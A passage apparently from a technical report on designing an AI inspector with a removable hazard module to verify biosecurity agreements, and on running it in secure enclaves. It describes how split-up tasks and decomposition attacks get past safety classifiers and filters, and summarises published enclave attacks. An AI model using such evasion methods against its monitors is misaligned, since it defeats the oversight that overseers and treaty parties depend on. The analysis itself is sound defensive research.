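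The monitoring half of this argument doesn't help with a stolen core, because nobody would be monitoring a host that runs it on its own machines. The only remaining obstacle is the extra cost, which falls as computing gets cheaper. The experiments above also provide little evidence about rediscovery, because they mostly measured how well a model predicted text or chose between short answers. A proper test would give the stripped core ordinary textbooks, a search tool and plenty of time to reason. If it then worked out the hazard, the whole core would need the same protection as the module. The core might also recognise violations without the module, in which case the builders could leave the module out.

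### Testing again after instruction tuning

Builders should run all these tests again on the finished inspector, because teaching it to follow instructions and give verdicts may blur the separation.

Harmless training can undo unlearning. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, reports that small amounts of fine-tuning on related but benign data can bring the removed knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking failed quickly when they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, while their filtered models gained none of the dangerous knowledge.

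Wikipedia text has little to do with weapons, though, and an inspector's lessons would be closer to the hazard, so the protein experiments are more relevant. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered three-billion-weight model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins only. Its predictions for viral proteins improved, closing 63% of the original gap with the unfiltered model. On a second set of viral tests, which shared no closely related proteins with the fine-tuning data, the figure was 33%. The filtered model had probably learned the task better rather than recovered facts about viruses. The unfiltered model also improved and stayed ahead. But someone who steals the core cares only about what it can do, and lessons in judging ordinary biology could make it more useful for dangerous biology even if they contain nothing dangerous.

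### Why a good predictor may be a poor judge

Roland and colleagues tested GRAM's modules on predicting text, but an inspector has to decide whether a paper breaks a rule. A model could predict a vaccine paper and a weapons paper equally well without being able to tell which one the agreement forbids. The difference may lie in a few sentences that barely affect the average loss. The verdict also depends on what someone could do after reading the paper, which loss doesn't measure.

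Two of Rathi and Radford's experiments come closest to measuring what field knowledge adds to detection. For their detector of medical words, they compared small models pretrained on educational web pages with the same models pretrained on half web pages and half medical papers. They scored the detectors with F1, which combines misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. Adding the medical papers raised F1 from 0.830 to 0.834 on one set of documents and lowered it from 0.880 to 0.877 on another. Extra knowledge of the field therefore made almost no difference to the easy job of spotting an entire field.

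In the other experiment, they trained chat models to refuse medical questions and answer all others, which is a crude kind of verdict. Models that had never learned from individual medical words refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. Models whose training data had whole medical documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. So a stripped core can learn to flag a subject it doesn't know, but it may also flag other subjects almost as often.

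Neither experiment involved a removable module or a fine distinction between permitted and forbidden work. Examiners who compare verdicts with the hazard module on and off should also try a module for an unrelated subject, because a module adds weights as well as knowledge. If the nuclear physics module improved verdicts on virology as much as the virology module did, the improvement would come from the extra weights, not from knowledge of virology.

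### Rare violations and false alarms

Even an accurate judge can produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose the inspector reads 10,000 documents, of which 10 break the agreement. It detects 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of permitted documents. On average it flags 9.5 of the 10 violations and 99.9 of the 9,990 permitted documents. Fewer than one in eleven of these roughly 109 flags is correct.

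The problem is worse if the inspector can give only one verdict on the whole collection. An honest host with 10,000 permitted documents would get about 100 flags, give or take 10 by chance, and the cheating host would get about 109. No threshold on the number of flags can reliably separate the two hosts, even though the inspector correctly classifies about 99% of the documents it reads.

A second check would help if its errors were independent of the first check's errors. With the same error rates, it would leave about nine true flags and one false one. But two models trained on the same examples tend to make the same mistakes, so the second judge should be a human expert or a model from different builders. The host will also want some way to appeal.

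The false-alarm rate also has to come down. At one in 100,000, an honest host would face about a 10% chance of at least one false flag in 10,000 documents. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, the builders would have to run the inspector on about 300,000 permitted documents with no false flags. Harmless documents are plentiful, but the test documents would have to resemble the host's, and the drug companies' unpublished results are unlike anything in a public collection.

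Existing detectors are a long way from this. Shilov and colleagues report that only 44% of the flags raised by the classifier O'Brien and colleagues used to filter training data are correct when it catches 98% of hazardous documents. That is acceptable in a filter, where a false alarm removes one harmless document, but in an inspector a false alarm would be a false accusation.

### Planted samples

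Both sides can check these rates by planting documents whose correct verdict they already know. The prototype auditor of private code passed a simple test of this kind when it rejected every codebase paired with the wrong paper. An inspector that detects less than 95% of violations has less than a 5% chance of catching all 59 in a planted set of 59. Catching all 59 is therefore enough to support a claim of 95% detection, provided the planted violations represent those a host would commit.

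Planted violations are difficult to test with because they contain the hazard, which the host isn't supposed to see. Permitted documents don't have this problem. The two sides can openly choose ordinary virology papers close to the limit, agree that they are allowed, and count how many the inspector flags. This measures false alarms, the host's main worry.

To test how the inspector handles violations, the two sides could rehearse with a harmless subject, using Roland and colleagues' Lisp module. They would pretend that the agreement bans Lisp, plant Lisp programs among other code, and read every document and verdict together. A rehearsal can show that the procedure works and that a module can improve verdicts, but not that the virology module contains enough virology. To test that, a few experts whom both sides trust would have to label real examples in private.

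During a real inspection, the samples should go in at random places after the host has committed to its data. Otherwise the host could learn which documents are planted samples and leave its own violations out of the batches that contain those samples.

### When the gate fails

A gate can leave the module off when the inspector needs it. Nothing in the output would reveal this, because a core that doesn't recognise a violation answers "within the agreement", just as a working inspector does with harmless data. If the module is on for a share g of the violating documents, the overall detection rate is:

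g × (rate with the module on) + (1 − g) × (rate with it off)

If the inspector detects 95% of violations with the module on and 10% with it off, and the module is on nine times in ten, it detects 86.5% of violations overall. That is tolerable if the failures are random. They won't be random if a program picks the module for each document, because the program is most likely to miss disguised documents.

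Natively Unlearnable LLMs would have particular trouble here. Ghosal and colleagues tested their model's knowledge of each fact by switching on the sinks of the article it came from. A host's document doesn't come from any training source, so this kind of inspector would have to guess which sinks to switch on from how closely the document resembled each source.

Switching the module on for the whole inspection avoids this problem, but an operator can still load the wrong module or none at all. Planted samples can catch that if they are violations the core usually misses. Suppose the inspecting side plants five and requires the inspector to flag at least three. At the same detection rates, a working inspector passes 99.9% of the time, and one with its module off passes less than 1%.

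The opposite failure is a module that stays on after the inspection, so that a host could keep questioning it. Examiners can test for this by submitting the same samples outside an agreed session and checking that the module no longer affects the answers.

### Documents written to mislead the judge

All the rates above assume that nobody wrote the documents with the inspector in mind. A cheating host would do so, and could reword a violation, spread it over several documents, or include text meant to steer the inspector's verdict.

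Spreading a violation across several pieces works well against current detectors. *AgentHazard* (2026) is a collection of harmful tasks for AI agents, split into steps that look innocent one at a time. Given only the first step, none of the safety classifiers tested flagged more than 5% of the tasks. Given all the steps together, the best flagged 27%. Three versions of one classifier, ranging from 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights, scored between 15% and 17%, which suggests that they were limited by their training examples rather than their size. These classifiers were looking for harmful instructions to agents, not forbidden training data, so an inspector might do better or worse. But an inspector that judges each document separately would be open to the same trick. The inspector should therefore read related documents together, and its training should include violations spread across several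 documents.

The builders can measure the remaining weakness by hiring a team to get planted violations past the inspector. An agreement should use the detection rate against that team, because the rate on ordinary samples applies only to a host that isn't trying to hide anything. The team should have the core's weights to practise on, because a host that has copied the core could practise against it for months without the inspecting side knowing.

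## Running the inspector in protected hardware

If the core passes the tests above, a host that copies it gains little. But the hazard module has to run in a secure enclave that prevents the host from accessing the module and the inspecting side from accessing the host's data.

Most enclaves on today's servers are confidential virtual machines. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. A program called the hypervisor runs several of them on one physical machine and can normally read everything inside them. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX are processor features meant to prevent that.

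### One sealed inspection from start to finish

Before the inspection, both sides agree on the program that the enclave will run. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by Pattern Labs and Anthropic for running AI models in enclaves, recommends a generic loader that fetches encrypted weights and data, decrypts them and runs the model. The loader should contain no secrets, because anyone with a copy could extract them. Both sides can therefore read all of its code. Each side then compiles it with a reproducible build, which always turns the same source code into the same file, and the two sides check that their files match. If only one side compiled the program, it could add hidden code.

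The host wants to check the inspector for hidden functions but isn't allowed to see the hazard module. Protected hardware partly solves this problem. The loader treats the module as a set of numbers to multiply and, whatever they compute, lets out only an agreed answer. The host still can't rule out that someone trained the module to leak a secret through its choice of answers.

The inspection begins when the host starts the enclave. The processor creates a random key that no software can read and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave writes to the memory chips. The hypervisor still manages the memory but can read only encrypted data. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) points out that the hypervisor can still see which parts of memory the enclave uses and when.

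Next comes measurement. As each piece of software loads, the machine hashes it and combines the result with a running value, m:

m_new = Hash(m_old, Hash(software))

The final value depends on every piece and on their order, so changing one byte anywhere gives a different result.

The hardware then signs this measurement to produce an attestation. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write it as:

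σ = Sign_sk(Hash(code), nonce)

Here sk is a secret key that stays in the hardware, and the nonce is a random number the checker has just chosen. Without the nonce, the host could record an attestation from an enclave running the agreed program, start a different program and play back the recording. The host and the inspecting side each send a nonce, then check the signature, follow a chain of certificates back to the chip maker, and compare the measurement with the one expected from the agreed program.

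If both sides are satisfied, they release their keys to the enclave. The enclave has already created a new key pair and put the public key in its attestation. The inspecting side encrypts the hazard module's key with that public key, so only the enclave can decrypt it. The host does the same with the key to its data. Either side can therefore stop the inspection by withholding its key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the server that holds such keys offline unless it is needed, which would also help control access to the module.

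The enclave now decrypts the module and the data, and the inspector reads the documents. It sends out its verdict with a second attestation that covers hashes of the weights, the data and the verdict. If the host committed to hashes of its data earlier, as in Cankaya's design, the inspecting side can check that the inspector read that data.

Finally, the enclave erases its keys and working memory, and the host cuts the power. Anything left in the main memory chips is unreadable without the key.

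### Extending the enclave to graphics processors

Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate chips with their own memory. An enclave on the main processor doesn't automatically protect them.

Some GPUs can form enclaves of their own. Nvidia's H100 has a mode in which it produces its own attestation and exchanges only encrypted data with the main processor. The program in the main enclave checks the GPU's attestation before sending it anything secret. If a GPU lacks such a mode, the main processor can block all other software from using it, but the data then travels between the two chips unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this arrangement isn't fully secure. A host that can attach equipment to the machine could read the hazard module on its way to the GPU.

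Even GPUs with their own enclaves had security gaps in early 2025. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, note that the H100 and its successor, the H200, did not protect data in their own memory the way main processors do. The GPUs also couldn't guarantee that no data remained after a job, so operators had to isolate them and switch them off and on again.

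The largest models need many GPUs, and every link between those GPUs needs protection too. An inspector small enough to run on one GPU avoids this problem.

### A model as the trusted intermediary

Two parties who won't show each other their data can sometimes give it to an intermediary they both trust. Shumailov and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind propose using an AI model as the intermediary, in an arrangement they call a Trusted Capable Model Environment. The parties agree in advance on the model, its instructions, what they may give it and what it may output.

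In one of their examples, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores private data unsafely. The model reads the company's code and can access its database, but it can answer only "YES" or "NO". This is nearly the same as the inspection in the biology data centre, except that the model here needs no dangerous knowledge.

Shumailov and colleagues set three conditions. The model must be stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one job to the next. The environment must control what information goes in and out, under fixed rules that everyone can verify. The model must also be trustworthy and capable enough for the task. They considered all three conditions only partly achievable at the time.

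An inspector could come close to meeting the first condition by freezing its weights and wiping its memory. The second condition is harder to meet. Shumailov and colleagues point out that using enclaves in practice restricts the parties to open models, because they can't fully check a system that contains secret parts. A hazard module can't be open. The researchers suggest having a public model examine the secret parts inside the enclave and report whether it found anything wrong. That could work for secret code, but is much less promising for a module's weights, which nobody can read like code.

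Shumailov and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, by asking it to check whether each colouring of a graph gave connected points different colours. It was right only 35% of the time and recognised only 14% of the correct colourings. Today's models are far better, so the result is weak evidence of what they could do. The researchers also noticed that the model was more often right when it wrote a program to do the checking. An inspector's builders should likewise leave counting and exact comparison to ordinary code and use the model only where assessing a document requires judgement.

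### A working system

Duddu and He built a system like this on an Intel server with TDX and an H100. They tested it with three language models of seven to nine billion weights. In the task most like an inspection, one party supplies a private document and others ask questions about it. The answers must be correct without revealing certain details. The documents came from a public reading test, and a program picked out names, places, dates and contact details as the secrets.

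An enclave alone doesn't protect those secrets, because the model can put them in its answers. Duddu and He therefore trained adapters that make the model resist hostile questions, and added an output monitor, a separate language model that reads each answer before it leaves. If the monitor finds a secret, the system rewrites the answer to remove the secret.

The table shows results for each model in the enclave, first without these defences and then with them. Answer quality is an F1 score based on the words an answer shares with the correct one. The leak rate covers hostile questions and counts paraphrased secrets as well as exact copies.

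| Model | Answer quality | Leak rate | Score on unrelated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0.64, then 0.62 | 100%, then 3% | 62.5%, then 57.2% |
| gemma-2-9b | 0.81, then 0.80 | 100%, then 1% | 72.0%, then 67.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.73, then 0.71 | 59%, then 2% | 65.1%, then 64.5% |

To produce the attestations, the system signs hashes of the model's weights, its instructions, the private inputs, the answer and the monitor's decision. This added about 0.1% to the running time, plus about a minute at startup to hash the weights. Earlier benchmarks that Duddu and He cite measured the overhead of running a model in an enclave at under 7%. The monitor added much more time. The models took two or three seconds to answer a question, checking the answer took another 8.6 seconds, and rewriting it, when necessary, took 29.4 more.

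An inspector that can give only two answers has no text to rewrite, so it could do without most of this monitoring. The monitor would also be hard to adapt, because it looks for particular names and dates, and nobody can list every sentence that would reveal part of a hazard module's expertise. The attestations and the low running costs are more useful to an inspector's builders.

Duddu and He assume that the enclave works and that suitable defences deal with side channels (indirect traces such as timing). Their leak rates cover only secrets that the program had picked out, so the true rates could be higher. They expect the method to extend to larger models but did not test any.

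### The price of relying on mathematics instead

Cryptography can keep data secret without a protected chip. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. Secure multi-party computation splits the data among several computers, each working on a part that is meaningless by itself.

Both are far too slow for an inspector. Duddu and He cite a system that takes about five minutes to produce each token with a model with seven billion weights. An inspector mostly reads, so a better comparison may be a homomorphic system that needs about ten minutes on a GPU to process 128 tokens with BERT-base, which has only about 100 million weights. At that rate, a 10,000-token paper would take 13 hours, and 10,000 such papers would take one GPU about 15 years.

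Zero-knowledge proofs let the host prove that it ran a particular model correctly without showing the weights to anyone else, but whoever produces the proof still sees everything. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that an existing system needs about 15 minutes to prove one answer from a model with up to 13 billion weights.

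The method from Anchuri and colleagues takes milliseconds because it checks only a sample of the calculation. The prover commits to every intermediate value in the model. The checker then picks a random output unit, verifies its arithmetic, moves to one of the units that feed into it, and continues back to the input. A different model would probably fail somewhere along this path. But the method reveals the values it checks, and they note that these leak information about the model. This might be acceptable for the core, but it would expose the hazard module a little at a time. For now, enclaves are the only practical way to run a large inspector on secret data.

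### Where the hardware boundary can lie

Enclaves are easier to check and defend when they contain less software, so builders might want to put only the hazard module inside one. Nobody appears to have tried dividing a GRAM model between protected and ordinary hardware, so this argument is an inference from how the model works.

If the core ran outside the enclave, the host could train a copy of the module from its inputs and outputs at each layer, and this may take little text. In Roland and colleagues' 800-million-weight model, each module has about two million weights per layer, and each token gives the host about 1,600 output numbers for that layer. After about 1,300 tokens, the host would have as many output numbers as the module has weights in that layer. That doesn't guarantee that the host could solve for the weights, because the module isn't a linear function, and a good imitation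 could take much more text. But an inspection of 10,000 papers at 10,000 tokens each would supply nearly 80,000 times those 1,300 tokens.

The enclave can't simply encrypt the module's output either, because the next layer of the core has to calculate with it. Calculating with encrypted numbers outside the enclave would bring back the extra computation that homomorphic encryption requires.

Builders could also divide the model by depth, putting the module only in the later layers. The early layers would then carry no hazard knowledge and could run outside the enclave, while everything from the first piece of the module to the verdict would stay inside. But a host that runs the early layers can alter their output so that a dangerous document looks harmless to the module. The enclave would have to repeat some of the host's work to catch this. It is also unknown whether a module confined to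 later layers would learn as well.

The whole forward pass therefore probably belongs inside the enclave, along with the program that turns files into text, the switch for the hazard module and the rule that converts the model's scores into a verdict. If that rule ran outside, the host would see the scores for every document and could use them to learn what the inspector looks for. Storage and networking can stay outside because they only need to handle encrypted data.

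This is practical for a moderately sized inspector. An 800-million-weight core takes up 1.6 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Duddu and He ran a much larger model and its monitor on one H100.

### Watching and attacking from outside

According to *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025), AMD and Intel both exclude side channels and sophisticated physical attacks from the threats their enclaves address. Cloud customers can often accept this because a cloud company has a reputation to lose and little reason to attack its own machines. But a state hiding a weapons programme has a strong reason to attack the machine running the inspector.

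The host controls the power supply, the room and all the software outside the enclave, so it can time each step and measure the machine's electricity use. Processors also have counters that record their activity, and Gloria Z notes that these can reveal secrets. But inspectors may want the same counters to check how much computing the host has done.

Builders can close some of these channels by making the inspector do the same work whatever it finds. Duddu and He's system always generates a fixed number of tokens, so its timing doesn't reveal the length of the answer. An inspector could also cut documents into pieces of equal length and keep the hazard module on for all of them. If it switched the module on only for suspicious documents, the extra work could reveal them to the host.

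Reference documents are harder to protect. If the inspector fetches only those that resemble the host's file, memory use patterns can show which ones matched. In a test of ordinary document search, Duddu and He found that someone who saw which records the system opened could pick out a relevant one 63% of the time. When the model read every record in a fixed order, the rate fell to 5%. The overhead grew from 233% with 10 records to 2,567% with 80. An inspector that uses reference documents should therefore load only a few and read them all every time.

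Researchers have also broken into enclaves using only software. In January 2026, a team at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security described StackWarp, a flaw that let a malicious host run its own code inside AMD's confidential virtual machines. AMD rated the flaw medium severity and had already released updates for it in July and October 2025, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026).

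Fabricked, an attack that ETH Zurich researchers disclosed in April 2026, was worse. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* explains that a host could tamper with the software that starts the machine, then read the enclave's memory and forge its attestations. The attack needed no physical access and worked every time. AMD has listed firmware updates that address it.

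Attestations can include the version of the processor's firmware, so the inspecting side can refuse to send its keys to a machine without the latest updates. It should also withhold them from old versions of the inspector's program, because Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker may start a retired version with a known flaw and use it to obtain the keys. These precautions work only against publicly known flaws, and a state that discovers a new one may keep it secret.

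### Physical tampering

Updates help much less against someone who can open the machine. In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that uses a small device placed between a memory module and its slot. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes an account that describes the attack as cheap, simple and complete in three minutes, though the attacker must also control the operating system. The attack worked against the latest enclaves from Intel and AMD. According to SecurityWeek, it also broke the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs, because that attestation relies on a confidential virtual machine on the main processor.

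*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces the weakness to how the processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address produces the same scrambled result as long as the key doesn't change. Someone watching the memory can therefore notice when a value repeats and sometimes work out secrets from the pattern.

A newer attack exploits a different gap, which is that the processor can't tell whether encrypted memory is up to date. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a device from $159 worth of parts that blocks some writes to memory, so the processor reads old data and accepts it. On Intel's TDX, they used this to read a protected virtual machine and to forge an attestation for a machine running their own software. The effect on AMD's system was more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. Both companies acknowledged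 the findings but said that attacks requiring physical access are outside their threat models.

For an inspection in a host's building, a forged attestation would be the worst outcome. The inspecting side would believe it was talking to a genuine enclave and would send the host the key to the hazard module. The host could also fabricate the verdict. Enclaves in the host's building protect the host's secrets much better than the inspecting side's, because the inspecting side never handles the machine.

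New hardware could fix both weaknesses. *TEE Anchor* reports that an older Intel enclave for consumer computers, which changed its encryption with every write, resisted this kind of attack. Server processors give up some of that protection to handle much larger memories. According to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the top two security levels set by the research organisation RAND, which apply to the most dangerous models, call for enclaves with protection against physical attacks. Server processors don't meet that standard until chip makers restore the missing protection.

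The alternative is to keep the host away from the machine. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes how to show that an enclave is in a guarded data centre. A separate security chip provides a statement signed by the data centre's owner, and the checker matches it with the enclave's attestation. *TEE Anchor* similarly relies on an organisation to vouch for its machines. These methods would help a company that rents computers from a cloud provider, but in an inspection the building's owner may be the attacker.

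Two rival states would therefore need a room that neither could enter alone, with locks and cameras from both. They would have to guard the machine from the moment it arrived. They would also have to check it before then, because *Proof of Cloud* assumes that nobody tampered with the hardware on its way to the data centre. The room would make the inspection slower and more expensive, but given the attacks of 2025 and 2026, it would be reckless to send a hazard module to an unguarded machine in a hostile state.

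### Signatures and recorded keys

A sufficiently large quantum computer may one day make it possible to forge an attestation without tampering. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, lists its signature method as ECDSA P-384, a form of elliptic-curve cryptography that such a computer could break. Post-quantum signatures are designed to resist quantum computers, but there is little public information about when chip makers will use them for attestation. Replacing the method could be slow, because the secret that a chip's signatures depend on is built in at the factory.

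The encryption that delivers the hazard module needs post-quantum protection sooner than the signatures do. A forged signature is useful only during an inspection, so the signatures can be replaced any time before quantum computers can forge them. But the host's network carries both the encrypted module and the message containing its key, so the host can record them today and decrypt them years later. The inspecting side should therefore use post-quantum encryption for that message from the first inspection, whatever signatures the hardware produces.

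### What a valid attestation can miss

Even a genuine attestation proves only that the hardware loaded certain software. The software may contain mistakes, and the measurement may leave out something important. For example, settings that the operator supplies at startup can change what a program does without changing its hash. Gloria Z reports that incomplete measurement was a major source of the vulnerabilities that the security firm Trail of Bits found when it audited WhatsApp's system for private AI.

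The most dangerous such setting in an inspector would be the switch for the hazard module. If the measurement covered the loader and the weights but not the switch, the host could start the genuine inspector with the module off and still get a valid attestation with the verdict "within the agreement". The builders should therefore include every setting in the measurement, and the signed verdict should record which modules were on. Planted samples provide a second check in case the builders leave something out.

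SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes work on another gap, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden. A user can check a genuine enclave and still send encrypted data to a different, malicious machine. The team tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. Meta's system for WhatsApp was among those affected. An inspection could reduce the risk by encrypting each secret directly to the key in the enclave's attestation, instead of relying on a secure connection. This still fails if the host can forge the attestation.

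### The machines outside the inspection

Even a perfect enclave would show only what happened inside it. Gloria Z points out that a host can run a second virtual machine beside the monitored one, and neither can detect the other. In her example, a data centre has 10,000 GPUs, each doing 10^15 calculations a second. If the host hid 1% of that capacity, it could do 10^24 calculations in a little over 100 days, enough to reach a strict limit on training in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

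In the biology data centre, the developer could give the inspector a clean set of documents and train on a different set elsewhere. The inspector would answer correctly about the documents it received. To catch this, the inspecting side needs evidence from outside the enclave, such as Cankaya's hashes of network traffic, measurements of electricity use, or surprise requests to repeat a piece of work. Gloria Z counts putting a tight limit on hidden computing among the problems that have no settled solution yet.

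The host might also start a second copy of the inspector and ask for the module's key again. If it got the key, it could feed that copy documents it chose and study the verdicts for as long as the copy ran. The key server should therefore release the key only once per inspection. The loader should accept only documents whose hashes the host committed to beforehand, and it should shut down after reading them.

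## Limiting what the verdicts reveal

Even if the enclave works perfectly and nobody can read the hazard module or the host's data, the verdicts still have to leave it, and each one depends on both secrets. Verdict leakage is whatever someone can infer about either secret from the inspector's outputs.

### Counting the bits

If an inspector gives n verdicts and each can take m values, there are m^n possible sequences of verdicts. The verdicts can therefore carry at most

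log₂(m^n) = n log₂ m

bits of information. A thousand yes-or-no verdicts carry at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, about one sentence of plain text. The virology module that Roland and colleagues built takes up about 98 million bytes. Even if every verdict revealed a full bit of it, copying it would take some 780 million verdicts.

Rowstron applies the same bound to the prototype that audits private software. Its auditor gives one of four answers to each question, and each answer reveals at most two bits, so a session of 40 questions reveals at most 80 bits. That is too few to extract a 256-bit encryption key, but four sessions might be enough, so the two sides should limit the total number of bits revealed across all sessions.

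The bound holds only if the inspector reveals nothing beyond its verdicts. If it can also crash or decline to answer, a yes-or-no verdict has three possible values and can carry 1.6 bits. The time it takes to answer can reveal more. Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, for instance 20 minutes, but 300 checks in a row would then take 100 hours.

Verdicts reveal much less than the bound when they are predictable, as in an ordinary inspection of mostly permitted documents. If the inspector flags 1% of documents, each verdict carries 0.08 bits on average, and 1,000 verdicts carry at most about 81 bits. Someone who wants to learn more has to choose documents that are each as likely to be flagged as not.

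### Verdicts as a guide to search

Ten verdicts of that kind can pick one candidate out of 1,024, because 2^10 = 1,024. Suppose a host has 1,024 research plans and knows that exactly one would break the agreement. It submits 512 of them together. If the verdict is "outside the agreement", the plan is in that half; otherwise it is in the other half. The host splits the remaining plans again, and after ten verdicts only one is left. The verdicts identify the plan without containing any of its text, which the host already had. The host lacked only the expertise to tell which plan mattered.

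So the number of bits limits how much someone can copy, but it doesn't limit how useful the answers are or rule out imitation. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday's *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit a model's explanations, describes an experiment in which 1,000 labels were enough to train a copy of a small handwritten-digit classifier to 95% accuracy. With ten possible digits, those labels carry at most 415 bytes. That was enough because the copier already had the images and a training method. Recognizing digits is far easier than assessing virology, but a host that had stolen the inspector's core would also start with a great deal, and could fine-tune the core on the verdicts. It is unknown how many verdicts that would take.

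A tool for avoiding danger can also guide a search for it. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes how Collaborations Pharmaceuticals showed this before a conference talk on misuse. The company changed its drug-discovery software to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within hours, the software had generated 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, though nobody made any of them.

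In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) objects that such software can't reliably predict whether anyone could make a molecule at reasonable cost, and expects nearly all of the 40,000 to be useless in practice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) similarly distinguishes predicting what a biological sequence does from producing an organism with hazardous properties. The experiment is good evidence that a program can use a danger detector to find things the detector would flag, but weak evidence that those things would work as weapons.

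An inspector would be less useful for guiding a search than the toxicity software. A score shows whether a small change helped, whereas a yes-or-no verdict changes only when a candidate crosses the threshold. The company could also run its software as often as it liked, and must have rated at least 40,000 molecules. An inspector that gives a few hundred verdicts couldn't support a search that large, but it could still help a host whose own scientists had narrowed the possibilities to a short list.

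How much a verdict reveals also depends on what the agreement bans. If it bans a whole subfield, the host learns from a verdict of "outside the agreement" only that the document belongs to that subfield, which it already knew. If the agreement bans only work that would succeed in making something dangerous, the same verdict confirms that the work would succeed. Negotiators who write a precise rule to spare legitimate research therefore make each verdict more revealing.

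### What permitted answers add up to

Someone can also put together a forbidden answer from permitted ones. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested this on WMDP questions about biology and chemistry that a safety filter flagged as unsafe. A small language model broke each question into harmless-looking ones, put those to a larger model behind the filter, and combined the replies to answer the original question. An attack typically took six exchanges.

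They measured leakage as

p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

where each p is the probability that the small model gave to the right answer, before or after the attack. With natural logarithms, a rise from 25% to 75% scores 0.82. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% scores only 0.02, because the small model still doesn't believe the right answer.

On biology, the average leakage was 0.95 with one small model and 0.59 with another. A standard jailbreak, which tries to trick the larger model into answering the forbidden question itself, scored 0.43 and 0.28. The harmless-looking questions also set off the filter less often. The new attack also scored higher on chemistry, though for one of the small models the difference could have been due to chance.

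These results show that a filter can approve every answer and still let the forbidden one through. The larger model replied in free text, so they don't show that yes-or-no verdicts would leak as much. But the answer to a four-choice question is only two bits, so two well-chosen verdicts could reveal it.

Glukhov and colleagues also prove limits on leakage. If each answer leaks at most ε on average, then k answers leak at most kε, provided the answers don't depend on one another in certain ways. To enforce ε, their system gives the real answer with probability t and otherwise returns nothing:

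t = min(ε / L, 1)

Here L is the most that a single answer could leak. If L is 0.5 and ε is 0.05, the system answers one question in ten and is a tenth as useful. This would help an inspector little, because it would have to read ten times as many documents to deliver the same number of verdicts, and those verdicts would leak as much as before. Simply limiting the number of verdicts would reduce leakage just as well.

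### Who chooses the documents and the questions

Verdicts reveal hazard knowledge mainly to someone who knows what the inspector read, and the host always knows that. A host that also chose the documents could arrange batches to search for the hazard knowledge. Cankaya's design prevents this by having the inspecting side pick the documents at random.

The host could still plant candidates among its real data and hope that the inspector reads them. But it would learn that a candidate is dangerous only when it received a verdict of "outside the agreement". The ten-step search would bring five such verdicts on average, which would seriously damage the record of a host that wants to look compliant. Testing disguises would do less damage, because each disguise that works gets a clean verdict.

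Developers will reasonably want to check whether a dataset is allowed before training on it. If the full inspector answered these requests without consequences, the host could use the answers to search for hazard knowledge without penalty. The inspecting side could count the requests towards the same limit as real inspections, or answer them with the core alone, which has no hazard knowledge to reveal. The core's advice would be less reliable, so a dataset it approved might later fail the real inspection.

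The inspecting side can misuse questions just as the host can misuse documents. Rowstron warns that the inspecting side could extract a secret key by asking whether its first bit is 1, then its second, and so on. If the agreement fixes a single question in advance, the inspecting side can't do this, but it also can't follow up on something unexpected.

### Formats, limits and delays

An ordinary program can enforce the format of the verdicts. In Rowstron's prototype, a filter blocks everything except the four permitted words. Shumailov and colleagues suggest defining the permitted outputs in a formal language and running the check in its own enclave. Both sides can read and understand a filter this simple.

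A fixed format loses nuance. When Rowstron paired each codebase with the wrong paper, 18 answers about code quality changed, even though the code was the same. Most seemed to be borderline cases. Rowstron concluded that people should read the detailed findings instead of relying on a one-word summary, and suggested reporting probabilities where more precision is needed. For an inspector with a hazard module, that extra detail would leak more information.

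Limiting the number of verdicts can also make violations harder to find, since the inspector may need hundreds of checks to have a good chance of catching one. Pooling avoids this because a single verdict on 300 documents reveals at most one bit, however carefully the inspector reads them. But a false alarm on one document then fails all 300, and the host isn't told which document caused the failure. The limit on verdicts also has to cover every facility the host runs, and other hosts that might share their verdicts with it.

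Holding back all the verdicts until the end of an inspection doesn't prevent the search through 1,024 plans. The host can number the plans from 0 to 1,023 in ten-digit binary. The first batch contains every plan whose first digit is 1, the second contains every plan whose second digit is 1, and so on up to the tenth. The host can then work out the forbidden plan's number from the ten verdicts, even if they all arrive together. The inspecting side can prevent this by choosing at random which plans go into each batch, instead of letting the host choose.

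Delaying verdicts is more useful against a search that builds new candidates from earlier results. If verdicts arrive every three months, ten rounds of such a search take two and a half years. But a real violation could continue for three months before anyone hears about it.

### Why scores and reasons leak more

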